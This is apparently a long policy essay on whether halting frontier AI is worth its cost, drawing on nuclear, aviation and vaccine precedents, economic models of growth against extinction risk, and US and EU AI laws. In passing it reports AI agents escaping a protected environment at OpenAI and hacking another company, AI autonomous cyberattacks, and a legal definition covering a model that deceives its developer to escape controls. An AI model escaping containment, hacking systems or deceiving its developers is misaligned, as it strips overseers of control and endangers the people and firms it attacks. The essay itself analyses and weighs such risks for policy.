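After Germany closed its reactors, researchers could work out which coal and gas plants increased their output. Nobody agrees on what would replace frontier AI. It could be older models, human workers, or similar models from developers outside the halt's reach. The San Francisco suit names only American companies, so Chinese companies could continue. A halt that left them out would remove less of the risk and might give the lead to developers with weaker safeguards.

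The private cost of an AI halt has to be forecast, because most of what people would lose does not exist yet. A reactor's output is easier to predict, since last year's output is a good guide to next year's. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to millions of additional deaths. But he runs a company that sells AI, so he has a commercial interest in the forecast, and drug trials cannot yet confirm it.

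Reactor accident rates can be estimated from past accidents, but AI has had many small incidents and no catastrophe. The plaintiffs cite press reports of thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar failures, including attempts to hack a university library and access to an Australian government health database. Amodei says that the July incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Such incidents show how often safeguards fail, but not how many failures would become disasters. Three years without a catastrophe are also very weak evidence, because they are statistically compatible with a yearly risk as high as 63%, and each new model changes the risk.

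The loss from one accident is the most uncertain term. The highest estimate for Fukushima was only about twice the lowest, whereas estimates for AI range from the cost of a bad cyberattack to human extinction. According to the complaint, Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, so insurance premiums do not provide an estimate either.

The other benefits of a halt come mainly from the extra time, and their value depends on how people use it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that today's models provide plenty of useful evidence. He believes one or two extra years, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

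### A bounded accident and an extreme one

The break-even probability is still *p\* = C / L*, where *C* is now the cost of the halt and *L* is the loss from one AI accident. The inputs here are invented, and both *C* and *L* count only Americans, about 340 million people who each consume $40,000 a year. A one-year halt that lowers their consumption by 1% for that year would cost $136 billion.

For a bounded accident, take the one Amodei fears most in the near term. He worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At $300 billion,

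*p\* = $136 billion / $300 billion ≈ 45%*

For an extreme accident, suppose that every American dies. At $10 million each, a common value of a statistical life in the United States, *L* is $3,400 trillion and

*p\* = $136 billion / $3,400 trillion ≈ 0.004%*

| What the one-year halt costs Americans | *C* | Break-even against a $300 billion botnet | Break-even against everyone's death |
|---|---|---|---|
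| 1% of consumption for one year | $136 billion | 45% | 0.004% (1 in 25,000) |
| 10% of consumption for one year | $1.4 trillion | never | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) |
| 10% of consumption for 40 years | $54 trillion | never | 1.6% (1 in 63) |

If the feared accident is a botnet, a halt has to be cheap and very effective to be worthwhile, and its threshold is higher than the one in three that the working paper found for Germany. If the feared accident is extinction, the threshold falls by a factor of more than 10,000, but it is not always tiny. The last row assumes that a year's delay makes people 10% poorer for the rest of their lives, which could happen if AI were about to bring extremely fast growth. In that case, the halt has to remove more than one percentage point of extinction risk.

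These thresholds apply to the risk that the halt removes, which is much smaller than the total risk. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a year of safety work would cut that to 9.9%. The halt would then remove 0.1 percentage points of risk, enough to justify it in the first two rows but not the third.

The VSL is also a poor guide here because it applies only to very small risks. Few people would accept a 1-in-63 chance of death for $160,000, the amount per person implied by the last row. If they demanded five times as much, the threshold in that row would fall to about 0.3%.

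A halt could also raise the chance of extinction, for example by letting a careless developer take the lead or by delaying a defence against engineered diseases. If it adds a probability *q*, the formula becomes

*p\* = C / L + q*

With a loss this large, *q* affects the result more than the economic cost does. A *q* of 0.1% outweighs the economic cost in the first row by a factor of 25. Two people can therefore agree on every dollar figure and still disagree about the halt, because they have different estimates of two small probabilities that nobody can measure.

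Counting future generations makes the money matter even less. If extinction also prevented the lives of a hundred later generations, each as large as this one, *C / L* would fall about a hundredfold. But *q* would not change, so people who care most about the distant future still have to ask whether a halt makes extinction less likely on balance.

### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built the best-known model of the choice between growth and safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which a journal published in 2024, he imagines that society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. The model works as follows:

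1. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate.
2. Each year of use also carries a constant chance *δ* that everyone dies.
3. A year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, since economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000.
4. It pays to run the AI for another year as long as *δ* × *v* is no more than 10%.

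At today's incomes, running the AI is worthwhile only if *δ* is below 10% / 6, or 1.7% a year. This is close to the 1.6% in the last row of the table above, because both calculations weigh a lasting 10% of consumption against a lifetime. Jones tried two values of *δ* that he admits are "completely made up". At 2% a year the AI should never run, while at 1% it should run until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10. The income at which that happens depends on the curvature of utility.

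Curvature, written *γ*, measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, *v* equals 6 + ln *c* when *γ* is 1 and 7*c* − 1 when *γ* is 2. With *γ* at 1, *v* reaches 10 only when consumption is *e*⁴, or about 55, times today's level. With *γ* at 2, it reaches 10 at only 1.57 times today's level.

| Curvature *γ* | Consumption when the AI should stop | Years of use | Total risk of extinction accepted |
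|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the curvature of utility is above 1, human well-being has an upper limit, no matter how high income rises. Even an infinitely rich society would be only somewhat better off than ours, so we should not risk much to get there. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result using a different model, in which the yearly risk rises towards a limit as the economy grows. With curvature above 1, people should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. At 1 or below, they should tolerate much more, and more still if growth is faster.

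Jones's case for caution weakens if AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives. The gain, like the loss, is then measured in life rather than money, so the ceiling on the value of money no longer matters, and large risks can be worth taking even with high curvature. The case for speed therefore depends more on medicine than on income. It also depends on who is choosing. Extra money still improves poor people's lives a great deal, and Jones notes that they would accept more risk than rich people for higher living standards.

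In the simple model, the weight society gives to future generations does not affect the result, because it applies equally to the existence they would lose in a disaster and the extra income they would otherwise inherit. This is a weakness when the real choice is whether to wait, because future people would lose far more from extinction than from a halt that delayed growth by a few years.

The model also treats the yearly risk as fixed, whereas the main argument for a pause is that safety research would lower it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added safety progress during a pause and ordinary growth without AI. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and in the corrected results some pause is best in cases where the original table had not found one. Amodei similarly objects to picturing AI as dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because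 he thinks the risk depends on how people build it.

### Waiting to learn, or learning by use

In Jones's model, society knows the risk from the start. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), study a society that does not know whether a technology will prove disastrous but learns over time. Jones summarises their result as showing that delaying adoption can be best if the harm is partly irreversible. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as evidence comes in. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption. Unregulated companies adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage.

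In an example with invented numbers, a technology is worth 10 a year for ten years if it is safe. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case using it does permanent damage of 200.

- Adopting at once gives 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average.
- Waiting a year, if that reveals the truth, gives 0.8 × 90 = 72, because society loses a year of benefits but avoids the damage.
- If people could instead withdraw the technology after one year and limit the damage to 20, adopting at once would give 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76, which is better than waiting.

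The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that if regulators discover harms only by watching people use AI, delaying adoption also delays the discovery. In the example, regulators would then learn nothing by waiting, and society would face the same gamble a year later with fewer benefits left. If a tenth of users instead tried the technology in a year-long trial, and the damage were also a tenth as large, the average result would be 0.8 × 91 − 0.2 × 20 = 68.8, compared with 40 from adopting everywhere at once.

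Gans is persuasive about ordinary harms such as fraud, bias or bad medical advice, which appear in use and which a company can correct. The history of the 737 MAX partly supports him, because the design fault became apparent only when airlines flew the aircraft, but 346 people died before it was fixed. His argument fails for harms that would be just as large in a small trial. A model that can copy itself to other computers could do as much damage from one laboratory as from a million offices. Researchers can also learn much without public use, as they did from the July incident. For these harms, Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay is stronger, provided researchers use the time to study existing models.

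### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom drops income almost entirely and asks how to give people alive today the longest lives. People now alive can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, and everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, they could expect 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, lengthens the average life if

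*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation gives 33%. He compares the choice to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

The 97% figure is a bad guide to action because it is based on an average. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years has about the same average as a certain 40 years, but almost nobody would give up the certain 40 years for that chance. Later versions of Bostrom's calculation allow for the declining value of extra years, and he still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

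His model of timing is more useful because it compares launching now with launching later. Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk of disaster, but people die in the meantime. He finds that the best delay is usually under ten years. It is short when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when it is very slow, because waiting gains little. The best delay is longer if people care less about distant years.

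The result depends heavily on how many people die during the wait. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% now and falls by a fifth each year, to 16%, then 12.8%. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk exceeds the share of people who would die that year. A constant death rate that leaves people 40 more years on average is 2.5% a year. But the world's 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of its population. Assuming a constant rate therefore makes a short wait look about three times as deadly as it would be.

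| What the wait costs | Yearly rate | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at a constant rate that leaves 40 more years of life | 2.5% | 3 years |
| Deaths, at the world's present rate | 0.76% | 8 years |
| Only the chance that humanity dies out from another cause (invented rate) | 0.1% | 17 years |

If the risk fell by only 5% a year, the best choice in the first row would be to launch immediately, despite a 20% chance of killing everyone, while in the second it would still be to wait about six years. Averages also hide a conflict between age groups. An 80-year-old has more reason than a 20-year-old to want an early launch, because they are much more likely to die during the wait.

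The last row measures the choice by humanity's survival instead of the lives of people now alive. Bostrom left that perspective for later work. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already weighed the one-off risk of launching AGI against the steady risk of extinction from other causes. He was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He also worried that people who care mainly about their own survival would accept much worse odds.

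Critics object to the paper's purpose as much as to its arithmetic. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, one reader expected people to cite the narrow calculation as general support for speed, although it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this perspective as the whole truth, but that it deserves a voice alongside others. That is a reasonable defence. The paper alone is not enough to argue against a halt, but any argument for one should count the people who would die waiting.

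The paper's practical advice is also more cautious than one would expect from the 97% figure. For many inputs, Bostrom would have developers move quickly to the necessary capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. This pause would delay release but not training, so it works only if a developer can safely keep a very capable model in the laboratory, and OpenAI could not contain its agents in July.

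### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

People on both sides of the dispute have good reasons to reject the comparison with reactors. The reactors that Germany closed had run safely for decades, and engineers understood how they worked. The San Francisco plaintiffs describe frontier models as black boxes that the companies do not fully understand, and say that no other industry is allowed to treat unsafe products as inevitable. On this view, halting AI resembles refusing a licence for an untested reactor design, so the cost of closing proven reactors is a poor guide to the cost of a halt.

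From the other side, Jones called AI "fundamentally different from nuclear technology" in a 2023 talk because its potential benefits are as extraordinary as its risks (summarised in Markus Academy, 2023). Germans could get the same electricity from other power plants, but if a halt stopped AI from curing a disease, patients would have no equivalent. This objection makes *C* larger, while the plaintiffs' objection makes both *L* and the accident risk larger, and both objections can be right.

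One rule from the nuclear cases applies even without an accident record, which is to compare a shutdown with cheaper measures that could remove part of the same risk. For a reactor on a dangerous coast, that was a sea wall. For AI, Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside companies with employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an agreement with China. If such measures removed half the risk, the benefit of removing the other half would have to justify the full cost of a halt. The plaintiffs doubt that the companies can remove much of the risk because, they say, no reliable method exists for controlling these systems.

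OpenAI's pause could help supply one of the missing numbers, which is how much risk a year of waiting removes. Others could estimate it if the company published how its models' rates of deception, escape attempts and other dangerous behaviour changed while its staff worked on safety.

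## Which institutional designs kept responses proportionate

Nobody yet has the numbers needed to calculate the costs and benefits of an AI halt, so officials who face a frightening incident will have to act without them. How well they do will depend partly on rules written beforehand about who may stop a technology, how much of it, on what evidence and for how long. The next table compares thirteen earlier responses on these points. It leaves out the American response to Three Mile Island because that was a long series of decisions by regulators, utilities and states.

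| Response | Who decided | How fast | What it stopped | Costs and substitutes counted first? | End date or restart criteria | Who investigated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German reactors, 2011 | Government | 4 days for eight reactors, 11 weeks for all | Every reactor | No binding test | None; permanent | Accident was abroad | Overcorrection |
| Japanese reactors, from 2011 | Ministers, new regulator, courts, prefectures | 14 months until the last one stopped | Every reactor | No binding test | Criteria after 28 months | Parliament's inquiry, among others | Inspections defensible; much of the later waiting an overcorrection |
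| US reactors, 2012–2019 | NRC | 12 months to first orders | Nothing; required new equipment | Yes, with an exemption for "adequate protection" | Not needed | NRC staff | Proportionate, except the 2019 rule, probably an undercorrection |
| Child seats on aircraft, 2005 | FAA | 10 years after first analysis | Nothing; no mandate | Yes, including road deaths | Not needed | NTSB, which wanted a mandate | Proportionate |
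| 737 MAX, first crash | FAA | 9 days | Nothing; new pilot instructions | Future crashes only | None | Foreign authorities | Undercorrection |
| 737 MAX, second crash | FAA | 3 days | One aircraft type | Not required | Proposed after 17 months | Foreign authorities, with NTSB findings | Proportionate; length disputed |
| Polio vaccine, 1955 | Surgeon General | 1 day for Cutter, 11 for all makers | One maker, then all | No | Stricter tests for each batch | New federal unit | Recall right; national pause hard to judge |
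| RotaShield, 1999 | Maker, with the FDA | 3 months from suspension to withdrawal | One vaccine | Not for poor countries | None; permanent | National study | Defensible in the US, very costly elsewhere |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | FDA and CDC | 1 day | One vaccine, all ages | Yes, before restarting | Review within ten days | Standing safety group | Reasonable for younger women, overcorrection for over-50s |
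| Cruise, 2023 | California DMV | 22 days | One company | No | Return once faults were corrected | DMV | Proportionate |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | NHTSA | Almost a year to check the fix | Nothing; software recall | No | None | NHTSA | Mild undercorrection |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Garante | 10 days after a data breach | One product in one country | No | Nine conditions after 12 days | Garante | Unclear |
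| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Commerce Department | 3 days after release | Two models, for everyone | None published | None published | Department's own testers | First days defensible, later weeks less so |

Acting quickly did not by itself lead to overcorrection. American authorities paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine within a day and restarted it ten days later. Germany shut down eight reactors within four days, a step it could have reversed, but then made the closure permanent before the summer. Making the closure permanent so quickly did much more harm than the initial shutdown.

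Scope mattered more. Each of the two nuclear shutdowns stopped every plant in the country, while most of the proportionate measures stopped one company, one aircraft type or nothing at all. But the undercorrections were narrow too, so a design that restrains excessive responses can also restrain necessary ones. The FAA only gave 737 MAX pilots new instructions, NHTSA only recalled Waymo's software, and a cost test removed most of the American flood rules in 2019.

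### How much thirteen cases can show

Six features that are either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, so thirteen cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. Governments also did not adopt these features at random. The broadest measures applied to nuclear power, whose substitutes were among the most harmful, so the cases cannot show whether the damage came from the breadth of the measures or from the coal that replaced nuclear power. The judgements of proportionality favour officials who weighed costs, because they rest on the same kind of calculation. They also rely on facts that nobody had at the time, such as how many clots the Johnson & Johnson vaccine caused.

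The main comparative study, *Policy Shock* (2017), has a similar problem. Its ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance find responses ranging from cosmetic changes that hide inaction to new agencies and stricter standards. In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose cases in which regulation changed because they wanted to know how it changes. They suggest that other crises, such as mass shootings in the United States and Hurricane Katrina, brought no significant change. The book therefore cannot show how often an accident leads to overcorrection.

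It does help to explain which accidents lead to serious reform. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), a talk about the project, the historian Edward Balleisen lists several conditions. Change is more likely when:

- reformers inside government already have a plan that opponents had blocked;
- the harm is severe and has clear victims and villains;
- people see the accident as something that could happen to them;
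- several similar accidents follow one another.

The response to an oil accident can be weak even when most of these conditions seem to hold. The 2010 blowout at BP's Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers and spilled nearly five million barrels of crude, according to the book's *Introduction* (2017). Yet four years later, Balleisen asked whether the reforms had been limited or cosmetic. He also noted that reform often takes a decade or more, so it was early to judge.

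### Independent investigators

A regulator that approved a reactor or an aircraft may share the blame for its failure, so a separate body should look for the cause. Balleisen distinguishes between ordinary policy channels, special commissions and permanent agencies such as the American NTSB or the Dutch Safety Board. A special commission usually disbands after reporting, so nobody is left to check whether the government acted. He lists independence, legal powers, funding and follow-up on recommendations as things to get right.

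The best evidence for the permanent model comes from aviation, where the NTSB challenged the FAA's assumptions about pilots six months after the 737 MAX grounding. Two aircraft had already crashed by then, so the model helped correct the problem but gave no early warning of it. The model also works only if investigators get honest evidence. Cruise's missing footage and Chubu Electric's false earthquake data would have misled an independent body as easily as they misled the regulators.

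An investigator should not also decide the remedy, as the NTSB's long campaign for a child-seat mandate shows.

### Narrow orders

An order that stops only one company or model leaves close substitutes available. When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, Waymo kept operating, and when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, airlines flew older 737s.

Officials can safely order a narrow measure only if they know what went wrong. After the first MAX crash, the FAA believed that better instructions would deal with the fault, and a second crash killed 157 people. The response to the 1955 polio vaccine accident was better designed in this respect. The Surgeon General first recalled one company's vaccine, then halted use of the others when investigators found that every company used the same weak process. A sensible rule would be to start with the product that failed and widen the order as soon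 as investigators find that other products share the cause.

How narrow a response can be also depends on engineering. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for everybody because it could not restrict them by nationality. If developers could already restrict one ability or one group of users, officials could order a less drastic measure.

### Cost tests and the duty to count substitutes

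A cost test requires officials to compare a measure's benefit with its cost before they impose it. It stopped the NRC from ordering filters whose measured benefit was about a tenth of their cost. The FAA also counted deaths on roads, which it does not regulate. No other agency in the table considered effects so far outside its own field before acting. Those who withdrew RotaShield, for example, had no duty to consider children in poor countries, where the vaccine would have prevented far more deaths than it caused.

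These tests can fail because of a poorly set threshold or inaccurate inputs. The NRC's backfit rule can block a cheap measure because its benefit is small, and removing the minimum required safety gain would solve this. Inaccurate inputs are harder to fix. The FAA's estimate of future 737 MAX crashes, for example, was too low by a factor of about 70.

The third failure is delay. Roberta Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* describes a US Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholders' rights in electing company directors. The Commission had worked on the rule for well over a decade, but a federal appeals court struck it down because the cost-benefit analysis was inadequate. A regulator cannot be expected to complete an adequate analysis in the week after an accident.

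The Johnson & Johnson pause suggests a way round this. The authorities stopped the vaccine first, without any calculation, and compared clots with COVID-19 deaths before deciding what to do next. A law could allow a short stop on suspicion alone but require a cost-benefit analysis to extend it. Officials would then have to count the harm from whatever people use instead, at the point when those losses start to mount. Where they lack data, they can publish the break-even figure instead of a guess. The FAA had no good estimate of how many families would drive instead of flying, but it was clear that a child-seat mandate would do more harm than good if even 5% did.

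### Review dates and sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. Romano argues that every financial law passed in a crisis should have one, because legislators have to act before anybody knows what caused the crisis and so adopt proposals written earlier for another purpose. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, required auditors to check companies' internal controls. Its drafters copied the provision from a 1991 banking law, and nobody analysed whether it suited public companies of every size. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest ones.

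Her second point is that mistakes persist because repealing a law requires both houses of Congress and the president to agree. A sunset clause reverses this, since the law lapses if they do nothing. By the review date people should also know more about the crisis and about the law's effects. She proposes four parts:

1. an expiry date, with five years as her example when agencies conduct the review;
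2. criteria for judging the law, written into it at the start, such as its effect on bank stability and on the cost of loans to small firms;
3. a panel of outside experts with its own budget and the power to demand information;
4. a timetable that forces a vote on the panel's advice even if a committee would prefer to ignore it.

John Coffee, another law professor, objects that banks would dominate the review, and that agencies already soften the worst parts of crisis laws. He thinks the greater danger is that a crisis produces too little reform. Romano replies that these objections contradict each other, because an agency that bends to banks cannot also be correcting mistakes sensibly. But an agency under constant industry pressure might weaken good and bad rules alike, which would make both of Coffee's points true. Her better reply is that a public vote in Congress is harder for banks to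 dominate than a quiet change to agency rules.

Coffee also points out that she faults Congress for legislating without evidence but offers little evidence for her own remedy. Some does exist from the late 1970s, when 35 American states passed sunset laws for their agencies. Studies found that the reviews improved how agencies worked, but these studies are few and mostly qualitative, and they cover routine agencies instead of crisis laws. The reviews abolished no major agency, and several states gave them up because part-time legislators had no time for them.

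Another objection is that expiry dates discourage investment. Romano answers that firms kept inventing financial products under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which Congress created in 1974 subject to periodic renewal and has never abolished. That may not hold for a reactor, which takes more than seven years to build and decades to pay off. Romano accepts that projects with long lead times, such as drug research, are different.

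Expiry can also remove a protection that people need. Stephen Breyer, before he became a Supreme Court justice, preferred forced reviews without automatic expiry, because a minority in Congress could otherwise end a programme by blocking its renewal. Romano would limit debate on the renewal vote so that a minority could not block it. Breyer's approach seems safer for rules against rare accidents, because those rules look unnecessary for years before an accident happens.

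Reviews work best for measures that officials can still undo, such as a vaccine pause or a suspended permit. A review date would probably not have kept Germany's reactors open. In 2015, 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out, and by then the owners of the closed reactors had little reason to keep them ready to restart.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) also disputes Romano's premise. It examines seven major American financial laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds no general pattern of panic. Close elections and a bank merger prompted some of the laws, and advocates' proposals rarely passed without large changes. If so, laws passed in calm times also contain mistakes, and there is no reason to review only the crisis laws.

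Who reviews a rule matters as much as when the review happens. Governments usually ask the agency that wrote a rule to review that rule alone, mainly for relevance and cost. Wiener and Bennear (2019), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, conclude that this suits only some purposes, above all making the rule cheaper. Such a review would have found nothing wrong with the NRC's 2019 rule, which was already cheap, because the problem lay in the provisions the commission had removed.

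Planned adaptive regulation sets in advance when officials will reconsider a rule and what evidence they will collect until then. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air-quality standards every five years. Romano and Levin (2021) present sunset clauses as an adaptive strategy. Dates alone do not make a rule adaptive, though. The Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, required 400 new rules and 87 studies, and regulators had missed 104 rulemaking deadlines by its first anniversary.

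Romano's plan for international banking rules would also let countries experiment. A country could depart from the common standard if it first forecast the effect on financial stability. Other countries' regulators would approve the departure unless they found concrete evidence of danger. They would then monitor the results and withdraw approval if the results were bad. This would limit the harm from a mistaken shared rule, but it would be risky for hazards that cross borders before anyone notices them.

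### Inspection by competitors

American nuclear plants take INPO's inspections seriously largely because an accident at one plant hurts every owner and the owners' shared insurer reads the inspection grades. INPO still missed the acid damage at Davis-Besse.

Banking regulation shows the risk of relying on companies' own measurements. The Basel II international banking rules let banks use their own risk ratings to decide how much capital they needed, and Romano calls the result an utter failure in the 2008 crisis. Inspectors from rival firms are a better check than self-assessment, but they can share the industry's blind spots.

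Insurance helped make INPO effective, but insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident at all. AI companies also face a legal obstacle, because subscribers have sued four of them under antitrust law for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A government that wants AI companies to inspect each other would probably have to give them legal protection.

### What the AI laws contain

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) has applied since January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to a state office, within 15 days in California and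 72 hours in New York. Both laws require companies to warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The European Union's AI Act differs from both because it lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to withdraw a model over its risks | No | No | Yes |
| Criteria for its return | None | None | None, though a developer's binding commitments can close a case |
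| Who examines incidents | Emergency services office | New office in the financial regulator | The Commission's AI Office, which can appoint independent experts |
| Duty to count the cost of withdrawal | No | No | Not specifically; EU law requires measures to be proportionate |
| Built-in review | Yearly state report from 2027 | Yearly report from 2028, with proposed changes to the law | Every four years |

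The New York law forbids large developers to operate in the state without a current disclosure statement, but this requirement concerns paperwork and fees. For other violations, the state can seek fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. SB 53 is similarly light. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. An earlier draft required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not.

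Neither California nor New York has an equivalent of the NTSB. Their offices must review AI incident reports, but the public cannot request them. CalMatters reports that California will share the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. New York's yearly report will be anonymous and aggregated. The NTSB publishes the cause of each accident, so that every airline and manufacturer can learn which safeguard failed. Some secrecy makes sense for AI, because a full account could teach others to repeat an attack. New York could go further, however. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's office can write rules, and the summary site PolicyRisk lists follow-up reports after incidents among the duties the office could add.

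The definition of an incident is a bigger gap. In July 2026 AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company. Under both laws, an incident counts as critical if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights and the result is death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and the result is death or injury;
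- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July escape hurt nobody, which rules out the first and third. The second probably doesn't apply either, since a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only the last could apply, and a developer could dispute nearly every part of it. The best-known warning so far may therefore fall outside both laws, whereas aviation collects reports of near misses because they can warn of fatal accidents.

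These laws' definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a large general-purpose AI model. The risk therefore still counts if a model whose safeguards have been bypassed reveals only what any free model would reveal. The comparison with other models was central to the dispute over Fable 5, and these laws would not have settled it.

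According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can find a weakness before an accident, which the NTSB usually cannot. But the companies they audit are normally their clients, so they may be less willing to criticise them.

The US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, Lawfare reported in October. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not check whether it contained criteria for delaying a model. The export controls that took Fable 5 offline came with no published restart criteria, independent findings or cost estimate,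 so they had fewer safeguards than state laws, even though those laws cannot stop a model.

### Early rules and the fear of a backlash

One argument for regulating AI now is that it prevents a worse reaction later. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that a single AI disaster could do to the industry what Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. It cites estimates that reactor construction fell by 72% worldwide after Three Mile Island and that countries were over 90% less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl. These estimates overstate the accidents' effect, since American utilities had placed their last order in 1978 and demand was already slowing.

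The United States already licensed and inspected its reactors in 1979, and the public still turned against them. Early rules can limit a backlash only if they prevent the accident or leave officials better equipped to respond to it. The 2021 vaccine pause lasted ten days because a safety group was already reviewing reports every week. Waymo kept operating after a fatal collision partly because it had disclosed the details and had years of published data. Rules that produce such records seem more likely to moderate a reaction than rules that don't.

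Opponents fear that rules only ever tighten. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano calls this a one-way ratchet, in which each crisis adds rules that later legislators do not remove. A rough calculation shows how much the fear matters. Suppose that early AI rules cost $200 million a year, and that a disaster might otherwise provoke a needless one-year halt costing $136 billion. Over twenty years the rules cost $4 billion. They pay for themselves on this ground alone if they reduce the chance of such a halt by

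*$4 billion / $136 billion ≈ 3 percentage points*

If tightening the rules raises their cost by 10% a year, the total is about $11.5 billion, and the threshold rises to more than 8 points. The calculation uses invented costs and leaves out any accidents the rules prevent.

Restrictions are sometimes loosened or dropped, so the record does not support a strict ratchet. Congress eventually repealed the 1933 separation of commercial and investment banking, Germany extended its reactors' lives in 2010, the NRC dropped most of its flood rules in 2019, and California removed the audits from SB 53 before it passed. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* describes other legal scholars who worry instead that attention fades after a crisis and companies then persuade agencies to weaken the rules. Romano's examples show that bad rules can last too long, but gaps in protection can also persist.

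All these arguments assume that a disaster would provoke a strong reaction, and forecasters disagree about that. Some people point out that COVID-19 killed millions without leading governments to take pandemics seriously. The forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* replies that a virus is nobody's product, whereas an AI disaster would have a company to blame, as Three Mile Island did, and that politicians would compete to punish it.

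Commenters on the post raise several doubts. Nuclear weapons programmes continued while civilian nuclear power declined, so an accident might restrict the public's access to AI but not the laboratories' work. Development could move abroad or continue in secret. Small accidents are more likely than large ones and might change nothing. If the cause were unclear, as with a nuclear warhead that detonates after a suspected hack, experts could argue for a year about whether AI was responsible, and by then the public would have lost interest.

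Balleisen's conditions support parts of both views. A disaster with a known company behind it, obvious victims and several similar incidents before it would probably bring real restrictions, while one with a disputed cause would more likely bring cosmetic ones. The events of 2026 fit this only loosely. After the July escape, OpenAI voluntarily stopped building more capable models and campaigners went to court, but Congress passed no halt. Nobody had been hurt, so these events are weak evidence of how people would react to a disaster with casualties.

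If the reaction to an accident depends on blame, it also depends on how well the accident is investigated. A permanent investigative body could establish within weeks whether an AI model caused the harm and which developer built it. That would make a strong response more likely when AI caused the disaster and less likely when it only appeared to.
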